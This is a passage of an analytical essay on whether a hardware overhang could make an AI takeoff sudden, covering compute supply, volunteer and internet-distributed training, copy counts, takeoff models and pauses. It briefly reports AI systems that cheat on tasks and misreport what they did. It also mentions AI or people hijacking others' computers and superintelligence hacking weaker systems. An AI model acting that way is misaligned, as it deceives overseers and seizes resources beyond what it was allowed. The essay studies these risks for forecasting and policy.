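How much hardware a discoverer could quickly use therefore depends on who they are. A large developer could divert machines it already controls. For example, half of OpenAI's chips would supply about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, enough to run 1.7 million copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each, while the other half kept serving customers.

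An outsider could easily rent a hundred GPUs, but getting a million would mean persuading the big owners to turn away existing customers. Deals of nearly this size do happen. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price. Someone who could demonstrate a human-level AI would probably find investors to pay for this, but the contracts would take time, and competing buyers would push the price up further.

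Production of new chips can't rise quickly enough to meet a sudden jump in demand. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory they need, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. In 2025, demand for AI chips raised memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles. A rush to exploit a new algorithm could make ordinary computers more expensive too.

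Electricity is less of an obstacle for hardware that is already running. By late 2025 AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. Switching their chips to a new program would require no new power stations, but putting idle home computers to work would add to demand. A million RTX 4090 cards at full load would draw 450 megawatts, and at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour their owners would pay about $1.6 million a day. Someone could use other people's machines without permission, but that is a crime, and owners who notice can switch the machines off.

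### What volunteers have supplied

Folding@home holds the record for computing power from volunteers' computers. It simulates how proteins move, partly to help find new drugs, by sending each computer a separate piece of work and collecting the result. In 2007 it passed 10^15 FLOP/s, before any supercomputer did, with help from Sony's PlayStation 3. Owners could leave the console running simulations when they weren't playing, and Inter Press Service reports that the scheme brought in 15 million users at its peak. Sony ended it in 2012. At the start of 2020 the network had just 30,000 computers.

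Volunteers returned within weeks during the pandemic. By late March more than a million computers had joined, with over 356,000 Nvidia GPUs among them, according to NVIDIA's *Virus War Goes Viral*. Their combined speed was about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s and soon reached 2.4 × 10^18, more than that of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers put together.

Those totals overstate what the researchers could use. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) explained that the project counted every machine that had returned a result in the past 50 days, so some of them had probably stopped. TechPowerUp's *Folding@Home Surpasses 2.4 Exaflops* described researchers scrambling to prepare enough simulations for the new volunteers. People needed time to put the hardware to use, even though it was free and the work was easy to divide.

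Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) still gives the 2020 figure as the record for any volunteer project, although home graphics cards had become faster since then. Volunteer computing seems to have been limited more by owners' willingness than by the supply of machines. The record was also only about a 16,000th of the combined rated speed of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. This comparison somewhat favours the AI chips, because their total counts 8-bit operations and protein simulations need more precise arithmetic.

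### Why a total of FLOP/s overstates usable compute

The table shows how long different collections of hardware would take to do 10^23 FLOP, Byrnes's figure for a human lifetime, if the machines could share the work perfectly.

| Hardware | FLOP/s | Time for 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 4 × 10^22 | 2.5 seconds |
| OpenAI's compute, December 2025 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 29 seconds |
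| One of the largest AI data centres, late 2025 | 3 × 10^20 | 6 minutes |
| Folding@home at its peak, 2020 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 11 hours |
| One RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 38 years |

The data-centre figure assumes the chips reach 30 per cent of their rated speed, while the rows above it use the full rating. On these numbers, Folding@home could have trained a human-level AI in half a day, but only if someone had known the algorithm and that algorithm suited a million small, unreliable computers with slow connections.

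Each machine needs enough memory for its share of the work. Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's estimate of the world's capacity to write text, has about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, so just storing them would take 21 RTX 4090 cards. Training needs several times more memory because the machines also have to store corrections to the parameters.

Data centres can run short of memory as well. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 had about 800,000 terabytes of fast memory in total. If each human-level copy needed 100 gigabytes of its own, the limit Byrnes adopted in 2024, the chips could hold 8 million copies. If each needed 100 terabytes, or one byte per synapse, they could hold only 8,000, even though they could do the arithmetic for 16 million copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Copies that shared their stored knowledge would need less memory.

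Slow connections are a bigger problem for training. Normally, each machine uses its own batch of data to work out a small correction to every parameter, and the machines combine their corrections before the next step. Inside a data centre, this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* estimates that the internet carries data 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than a data centre's own network. Pluralis develops training over the internet and argues that this obstacle can be overcome.

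For a model with 10 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at 16 bits each is 20 gigabytes. A line of 100 megabits per second carries 12.5 megabytes per second, so sending the set takes 20,000 / 12.5 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, the machine spends more than 99 per cent of its time waiting. Typical home connections are slower, uploading at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

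Home computers also join and leave the network. If each of 1,000 machines has a 1 per cent chance of dropping out in any given hour, the chance that all of them last the hour is about 1 in 23,000. The software has to keep running without the missing machines and let them catch up when they return. Epoch AI regards this as a difficult engineering problem rather than a lasting barrier.

Finally, some work has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of this on a program that runs on *n* machines:

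speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

where *s* is the share of the original running time that nobody can divide. If *s* is 1 per cent, a thousand machines make the program about 91 times faster, and a million make it just under 100 times faster.

Training is partly sequential, because each correction starts from the parameters the last one produced. Adding machines also means moving more data between them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, developers couldn't efficiently train a model with more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. That is about 40 times Grok 4's training compute, or 200,000 human lifetimes at 10^23 FLOP each. This limit may soon matter for the largest LLMs, but it would hardly matter for an algorithm that needs as little compute as Byrnes expects.

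### Training over the internet

Developers have found ways for machines to exchange much less data during training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large companies could use these methods to link their own data centres, and communities could use them to pool machines over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a company training run that would use ten gigawatts across a dozen sites. But those sites would have dedicated cables and a single owner, so we can learn much about scattered hardware only from community training.

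The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each node, which can be one computer or a whole cluster, holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The nodes then share the total change to their copies since the last exchange, combine these changes, and continue from the result. Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

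In the example above, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds and the exchange still takes 1,600, so the machine spends 76 per cent of its time training instead of less than 1 per cent. (This ignores the time to receive the other nodes' changes.) Later versions also send less data at each exchange. Rounding each number to 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the 1,600 seconds to 400, which raises the training share to 93 per cent. Nodes can also send only the largest changes and save the others for later, or send one part of the model while they continue training, which removes most of the remaining wait.

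These savings make the trained model worse, because its separate copies drift apart between exchanges. Going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase in nodes had the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

DiLoCo also requires every node to have enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research instead divides the model's layers among the machines, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. By compressing those results up to a hundredfold, the company has trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers' computers.

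At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet were still small by the standards of leading AI companies. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. Its nodes typically trained alone for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, it scored about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained with similar compute at around the same time. The slow internet connections therefore seem to have done little harm to INTELLECT-1's quality, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

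The other large runs were an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis and a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, from Nous Research. None of the three used more than about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Covenant72B, with 72 billion parameters, was still in training. Its training network, Templar, ran at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 300 times slower than one of the largest data centres.

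Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pre-training does. Most of the work is generating trial answers, which each machine can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way.

Little of this hardware resembles an idle home computer. *I can do it with a distributed heart*, a press article about INTELLECT-1, describes 30 clusters of eight GPUs each, with at most 14 clusters (112 GPUs) online at once. These GPUs were already assembled in racks.

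Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to limit these projects for some time. It estimates that combining known methods could allow a model about 16 times larger than INTELLECT-1, trained with about 250 times the compute, though nobody has tested all the methods together at that scale. Getting enough machines looks harder. The compute used in the largest internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

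Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last that long. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the training compute of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network suggests that a network could grow larger if its members expect to earn money. Its members have installed equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI hardware could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's own machines couldn't be used for this, because their chips can do only one kind of calculation. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but that they probably won't match the largest companies this decade.

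### One card or thousands

Matching the largest companies may be unnecessary if premise 2 is true. At Templar's speed, 10^23 FLOP takes about 31 hours, so internet networks already have enough computing power for the kind of learner Byrnes describes. Whether they could use that power for such a learner depends on how many machines have to work together and how closely.

If one graphics card can train and run the system, internet speed hardly matters. Each computer has to download the trained system only once, which takes a little over two hours at 100 megabits per second if the system is 100 gigabytes. The copies can then work separately, as Folding@home's computers did. Internet speed also matters little if the system is trained on ten rented data-centre GPUs but runs on one gaming card.

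Scattered computers do much worse when a single copy of a model needs many of them. A 500-gigabyte model spread over 21 homes would have to pass its intermediate results through all 21 for every token it generated. At 20 milliseconds per connection, the delays alone would total about 0.4 seconds per token, limiting the model to two or three tokens a second in each conversation. Epoch AI assumed that users of a commercial service expect at least 35 tokens a second. The network could handle many conversations at once, so its total output might still be useful, but each conversation would be slow.

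Training a brain-like learner on scattered cards might be harder still. About 460 RTX 4090 cards could do 10^23 FLOP in a month if they shared the work perfectly. But fitting thirty years of experience into a month means running 360 times faster than a person. A thought that takes a person 0.3 seconds would have to take less than a millisecond, but light needs about 20 milliseconds to travel through 4,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Cards in distant cities therefore couldn't share the work of each thought, so they would have to learn from different experiences and then merge the results, as nodes do in DiLoCo.

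Merging works for LLMs because averaging several slightly different versions of the same network usually produces a good network. Nobody knows whether an undiscovered algorithm would allow merging. If it didn't, training in a month would require a single cluster with fast internal connections. If training took 10^23 FLOP, about 40 H100s at peak speed would be enough, and many organisations could rent that many.

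## What spare hardware implies for takeoff speed

Suppose someone finds a general learning algorithm that needs little computing power, and can get far more hardware than it needs. Premise 5 is that the extra machines would make AI more capable. A fast takeoff also requires premise 4, that the discovery comes only after hardware has become plentiful. If it came earlier, capability would rise along with the supply of chips.

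### More copies, faster thought or larger systems

The owner of spare machines can run more copies of an AI, run each copy faster, or build a larger system. The number of copies at human speed is

copies = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per copy

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Doing that in 100 days needs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If a human-level system runs on 10^15 FLOP/s, the machines that trained it could run about 60,000 copies as soon as training ended. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) quotes a range of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the human brain, and the higher figure would cut the number of copies to about 6,000.

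The discoverer of an algorithm that needs little compute would start with far fewer copies. A learner that needs thirty years of experience, as a person does, has to go through it about 110 times faster than a person to finish in 100 days. The cluster that trains it can therefore run about 110 copies at human speed afterwards. This number doesn't depend on how much compute each copy needs, because a more demanding algorithm would also need a larger training cluster. A small group with rented GPUs could run about a hundred copies, and would need other people's machines to run thousands.

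Large developers already have those machines. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run if its chips generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction. If each copy instead needs 10^15 FLOP/s, OpenAI's chips could run about 3.4 million, which is within a factor of six of the first estimate despite the very different method. Both estimates would be far too high if expert-level work required much more computing per problem than models use now.

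An owner might run 600 copies at 100 times human speed instead of 60,000 copies at human speed. Either group does 60,000 person-years of thinking in a year. The larger group does just as well on work that can be split into independent parts, such as answering customers' questions or testing many drug candidates. But if a problem needs ten years of thinking at human speed, and each step depends on the last, the 60,000 copies still take ten years, while one fast copy takes 37 days. Fast copies also have to wait for the outside world. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project, thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project only 4.8 times faster.

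Hutter separates speed from intelligence by imagining software minds in a simulated world. If the minds and their world speed up equally, the minds notice nothing and make the same decisions. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about everything they observe and should make better decisions, although there may be a limit to what they can work out from the same information. If the extra compute is used to add more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society might invent things faster, but Hutter saw no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent that decision is.

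Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster. A larger system might likewise have thoughts that no number of smaller ones would have, but only if its algorithm uses the extra compute well. Many search and planning programs keep improving with more compute until they find the best possible answer, while learning programs in realistic settings tend to level off before reaching it. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, also leave no room for improvement once a system plays perfectly.

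Go gives a rough idea of how much extra compute improves an AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to Byrnes's argument for a simple core of intelligence, estimated that ten times as much training compute raised AlphaGo Zero by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability. (Someone 2 standard deviations above the average is better than about 98 per cent of people.) He therefore thought going from a skilled player to one far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expected about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

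If a human-level learner needs 10^23 FLOP, 300 times that is 3 × 10^25, well below what Grok 4 used. Even 40,000 times is only about eight times Grok 4's total. A large company could therefore take an algorithm that needs so little compute far beyond human level just by adding hardware, if its returns resembled these. That makes Premise 5 quite plausible for whoever controls a large data centre. A group with ten GPUs would need much better returns or a way to get more machines.

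### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, hardware-limited AI would arrive early and then grow only as fast as the supply of computers, while software-limited AI would arrive late and take off sharply. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that it is hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth takeoff.

He had some evidence that software was the harder part. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. More hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often led to larger improvements.

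The conclusion that an overhang requires a late discovery looks weaker now than in 2010, because training today's AI takes much more compute than running it. If human-level AI needs the largest training run anyone can afford, it is hardware-limited by Shulman and Sandberg's definition. Its makers could still run tens of thousands of copies on the day training ended, so there would be an overhang even without a late discovery.

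Chess is an exception to the claim that a later takeoff would be sharper, since its large hardware overhang in the 1990s did not end in a sudden jump. AI could also arrive late and smoothly if general intelligence requires many separate inventions. A sharp takeoff requires a last missing piece that makes an enormous difference by itself.

If inventions have to come in sequence, as Sandberg thinks, a late takeoff would also be less explosive. A million AI researchers would still have to wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. Thinking faster than people could shorten part of each step, but it couldn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month. The surplus would still matter a lot outside AI research, where a million more workers could take over ordinary jobs.

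Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a simple model of how much spare hardware a fast takeoff would need. He defines "headroom" as the compute available when software reaches human level, divided by the compute that a human-level system needs. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and the available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the software takes about 12 years to get from human level to superintelligence, headroom of 8 is enough, because capacity grows nineteenfold in that time. With headroom of 2, a shortage of computers delays superintelligence, and with headroom of 0.75 it delays human-level AI as well.

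A faster takeoff needs much more headroom. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, the software goes from human level to superintelligence in less than half a year, during which capacity grows by only about 12 per cent. Avoiding a delay would require headroom of almost 90. With headroom of 8, there would not be enough computers for the finished software for another ten years, or a little over two and a half years if capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips recently has. Burtsev chose his numbers only for illustration, and nobody knows how much more compute superintelligence would need. But an overhang matters most when software improves very quickly, since chip production can keep up with slower improvement.

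### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

Most arguments for a fast takeoff involve AI improving itself, but Byrnes expects one even without that. He thinks that once the undiscovered kind of AI he predicts does anything impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The 2025 forecast *AI 2027* estimates that crossing a similar gap would take millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the transition to last two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points in the same week.

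In Bostrom's ratio, growth equals optimization power (the effort put into improving AI) divided by recalcitrance (how hard AI is to improve). People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually think that AI will get harder to improve but that AI researchers will supply an enormous amount of effort. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once someone has the right algorithm, so a few people could do it. He also thinks an AI good enough to automate AI research would already be good at nearly everything else, and its later self-improvement would hardly affect the outcome.

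His main reason is that he believes intelligence has a simple core. He also argues that LLMs were useful long before they could carry out a project alone because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work things out from experience. Until it was very capable, it would do nothing that LLMs didn't already do better, so few people would notice it or pay for it. To do original intellectual work that LLMs can't do, it would need almost every mechanism that superintelligence needs. After that, developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, or let copies share what they had learned.

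AlphaGo Zero offers some support for a fast takeoff. Between about the 15th and the 40th hour of training, one version went from the level of roughly the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, using less than three times the compute it had already used. But Greenblatt pointed out that Go programs as a whole took many years to get through the human range. The final, larger version of AlphaGo Zero also seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. This training run came after years of work on the algorithm, the stage that Byrnes expects to be short.

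He also argues that anyone who expects slow progress should be able to say what would cause the delay. The obstacle would have to allow an impressive early system but then hold back superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one that would. If researchers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain. This is a fair challenge to his critics, but when nobody knows the algorithm, being unable to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists.

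### Why weaker versions might come first

Paul Christiano has long argued for a more continuous takeoff. He reasons that before anyone has a very powerful technology, someone will have a worse version that is already worth money. Investors will pay to improve it and other developers will copy it, so the final step will be small. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extremely fast by historical standards.

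This argument applies to spare hardware, because developers could use the surplus to make up for an inefficient algorithm. Suppose the first version of a brain-like AI needs 1,000 times as much training compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. At 10^23 FLOP per lifetime, that is 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. A large company could train it immediately, while a group with ten GPUs would have to wait for the algorithm to become about 1,000 times more efficient. That would take three years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and more than six if it improved threefold. Greenblatt therefore expects someone with a very large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

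If this is right, the same hardware that makes an overhang possible also makes it less likely that a breakthrough will happen first on a small machine. It could be wrong for two reasons. First, compute can't make up for every fault, so an algorithm that lacks an essential part might learn almost nothing on any machine. Second, a company with a large cluster has to try the idea, and it may not do so while the idea looks like a curiosity. Byrnes thinks the right algorithm will probably come from a small field that most people ignore until shortly before it succeeds.

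Greenblatt also doubts that the work would take only 30 person-years. Raising the algorithm's efficiency from a thousandth of the brain's to the brain's own level is the sort of obstacle Byrnes says he can't find. Until that happens, an early system could do some tasks very well, but surpassing people at everything would be too expensive. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade, whether or not it begins with LLMs.

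Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether developers could make an early version useful by training it on human writing, as they do with LLMs. Byrnes thinks this would hurt. He argues that a person would probably learn less if her brain made her repeat whatever she had heard others say in the same situation. Greenblatt answers that LLMs gain broad abilities from training on miscellaneous computer code, so their learning isn't simple repetition. Even if Byrnes is right about the best version of the algorithm, developers may accept a worse one that earns money sooner. In Go, the original AlphaGo started by imitating human players, and AlphaGo Zero, which didn't, came later.

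Both sides also appeal to human evolution. Humans became far more capable than other apes within a few million years, so perhaps AI will make a similar leap. Christiano replies that natural selection wasn't favouring the ability to build up culture, since an individual ape gains little from passing on what it knows. Developers select for usefulness all the time, so they are less likely to leave a simple and very useful change undiscovered.

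A critic of this answer pointed out that developers can pursue the wrong approach for years while hardware keeps improving, as AI researchers did when they neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Usefulness can also rise abruptly when a skill improves smoothly. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a technique correctly, it passes through about ten learners on average before someone makes a mistake, and raising that chance to 95 per cent doubles the number to about twenty. An AI that makes fewer mistakes per step can likewise finish much longer tasks. Such a jump doesn't require a new algorithm, though, and developers who measure their systems' mistakes can often see it coming.

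### Language models may get there first

LLMs might already do most of what people hoped to get from a new algorithm by the time anyone finds one. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that LLMs would remain research tools like search engines and programming software, rather than become independent researchers.

Developments since then have weakened that claim. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of the company's AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Another AI system went beyond what a search engine does by generating research ideas, running the experiments and writing a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Chan and colleagues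 say some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months.

Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and the systems still have serious weaknesses. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. So Byrnes could still be right that LLMs won't reach superintelligence, but they are now much more likely to help find whatever comes next.

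If they do, the discovery is less likely to come from an individual working at home. The companies with the most AI researchers also have the most chips, so an algorithm discovered at one of them could run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once. That would make the takeoff less surprising to the rest of the industry but no slower.

LLMs also make spare hardware more expensive, because a new algorithm would have to earn more per chip to displace an LLM doing valuable work than to displace a system that selects advertisements. If LLMs already did human-level research, an algorithm that did the same research with a tenth of the compute would be extremely profitable, but it would be improving an existing industry. Byrnes replies that several years of moderately capable AI would not prevent the later jump, because a superintelligence could outbid, outwit or hack the weaker systems wherever it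 appeared. That is true if the gap between them is very large, but capable LLMs could narrow it, for example by helping owners secure their computers before anyone tries to take them over.

### Acceleration from software alone

AI systems that do research could also create an overhang themselves. If they halve the compute each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies to work on the next improvement. Hutter considered an intelligence explosion with fixed compute implausible, even with better algorithms. Several groups have since tried to work out when this feedback would be strong enough to cause one.

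*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates the period after AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They assume that the supply of chips stays fixed and that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, which makes 900 times as much research labour. They guess that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.

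Whether progress speeds up further depends on a number *r*, the returns to research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency adds enough research labour to make the next doubling come sooner. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than research labour grows, so progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden use values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assume software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

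They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent. They stress that many inputs are guesses. They also think progress won't be 30 times faster unless someone finds a major new paradigm. Their forecast is therefore mostly about accelerating today's methods, and it leaves out the sudden discovery in the overhang argument.

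The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion with historical data. It uses estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. With the average of their results, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about 17 months. But in two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* extends well below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains that researchers attribute to better software may have needed the extra hardware.

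A main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments use compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a standard formula from economics:

Y = [½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The parameter *ρ* measures how well labour can replace compute. If *ρ* is negative, progress requires both. With *K* fixed at 1, *L^ρ* then shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so *Y* can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For *ρ* = −0.2, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^5, or 32.

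| ρ | Speed with 900 times the labour | With a million times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

At *ρ* = −0.4, going from 900 times the labour to a million times adds almost nothing to output. If that value describes AI research, most of the copies that an overhang makes possible would contribute little to it and would be more useful elsewhere.

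The value of −0.4 comes from American manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to AI research. Economists measured it where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they studied the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson argues that AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments, stop bad ones early and find improvements that need few experiments. More efficient algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs. He thinks *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0, and he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year. He gives good reasons to expect a higher *ρ* than in manufacturing, but they don't establish how much higher.

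Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per researcher. This suggests that compute and labour can replace each other very easily. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at nearly full size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the same data suggested that labour could hardly replace them.

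The 27 observations are too few to distinguish between these two descriptions. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Developers could settle much of the dispute by publishing how they divide compute between experiments and other uses, and by testing how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

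A new algorithm that needed little training compute would largely avoid this bottleneck at first. If a full training run took 10^23 FLOP, a cluster the size of Grok 4's could do 5,000 of them in 100 days. AI researchers would have plenty of compute for experiments until the largest useful training runs grew to fill the cluster. An overhang could therefore make software-driven acceleration more likely, as well as provide machines to run the first copies.

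Even then, each improvement has to go into a new system before that system can find the next one. Burtsev's other September 2026 result concerns this delay. He defines a reproduction number, which is above 1 if each improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next round. If the number is 2 and a round takes six months, a gain can double at most once every six months. Extra machines would speed up such a takeoff only by shortening the rounds or making each round more productive.

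### Pauses and limits on data centres

A pause in AI development could add to an overhang if chip production continued. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the stock of AI chips would grow about 120-fold during a five-year pause. Afterward, developers could immediately train much larger models with the same algorithms, and a new algorithm would have far more hardware to run on. The real increase would probably be smaller, since companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't use them to develop better models.

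The pauses of 2026 were much too short to add much to a hardware overhang. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, during which the world's stock of chips would have grown by less than 4 per cent. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A pause at one company mostly changes which company is ahead, because its competitors can still train their models. OpenAI could also still use its chips to serve customers with older models.

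The effects of a long international pause would depend on what it covered. If it stopped only large training runs, researchers could keep looking for better algorithms on small machines while chips accumulated, which is how premise 4 would come true. If it also slowed chip production, the surplus would grow less. A pause might still be worthwhile, because people could use the time to make AI safer. Governments could reduce the jump in capabilities when the pause ends by letting developers scale up in stages. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period and setting safety requirements that developers must meet before they continue.

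Sandberg considered the same problem in 2010. He thought that if AI was heading for a late, sharp takeoff, people could try to solve the software problems early, while hardware was still scarce, or deliberately slow Moore's law. He thought the first would be very hard and few people would want the second. A late breakthrough would surprise nearly everyone, so there was little incentive to fund years of protection against it. He was more hopeful about brain emulation, which copies a particular brain in software and might arrive early enough for hardware to limit it. People could speed it up right away by working harder on brain scanning and neuroscience. But if the neuroscience took too long, emulation could also arrive late, when the same surplus of hardware existed.

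Rules based on training compute would miss the kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects. A learner that needed 10^23 FLOP would fall below a 10^26 FLOP threshold by a factor of 1,000. The hardware would also be hard to pick out, since ten H100s are about one two-millionth of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025, and a gaming card used for training at home looks like any other. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. The researchers most likely to find it work on toy models and publish openly, and he sees no realistic way for governments to stop them. Some of them present their work as a safer alternative to LLMs, so he fears that campaigns against LLMs could help them.

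Limits on large data centres would still affect what happened after the discovery. The cluster that trained the first system could run only about a hundred copies, and running a million would require machines that a regulator can find. Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and ways to pause particular workloads. These measures would slow a company or an AI that had to rent its hardware openly, but would do much less against one that could break into other people's computers.

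The same limits would also apply to the inefficient first version that Greenblatt expects, since it would need a large cluster. This would give regulators some warning before the algorithm became cheap enough for everyone to run. But if they prevented large companies from training that version, a small group might improve the algorithm on unregulated machines and be the first to get it to work.
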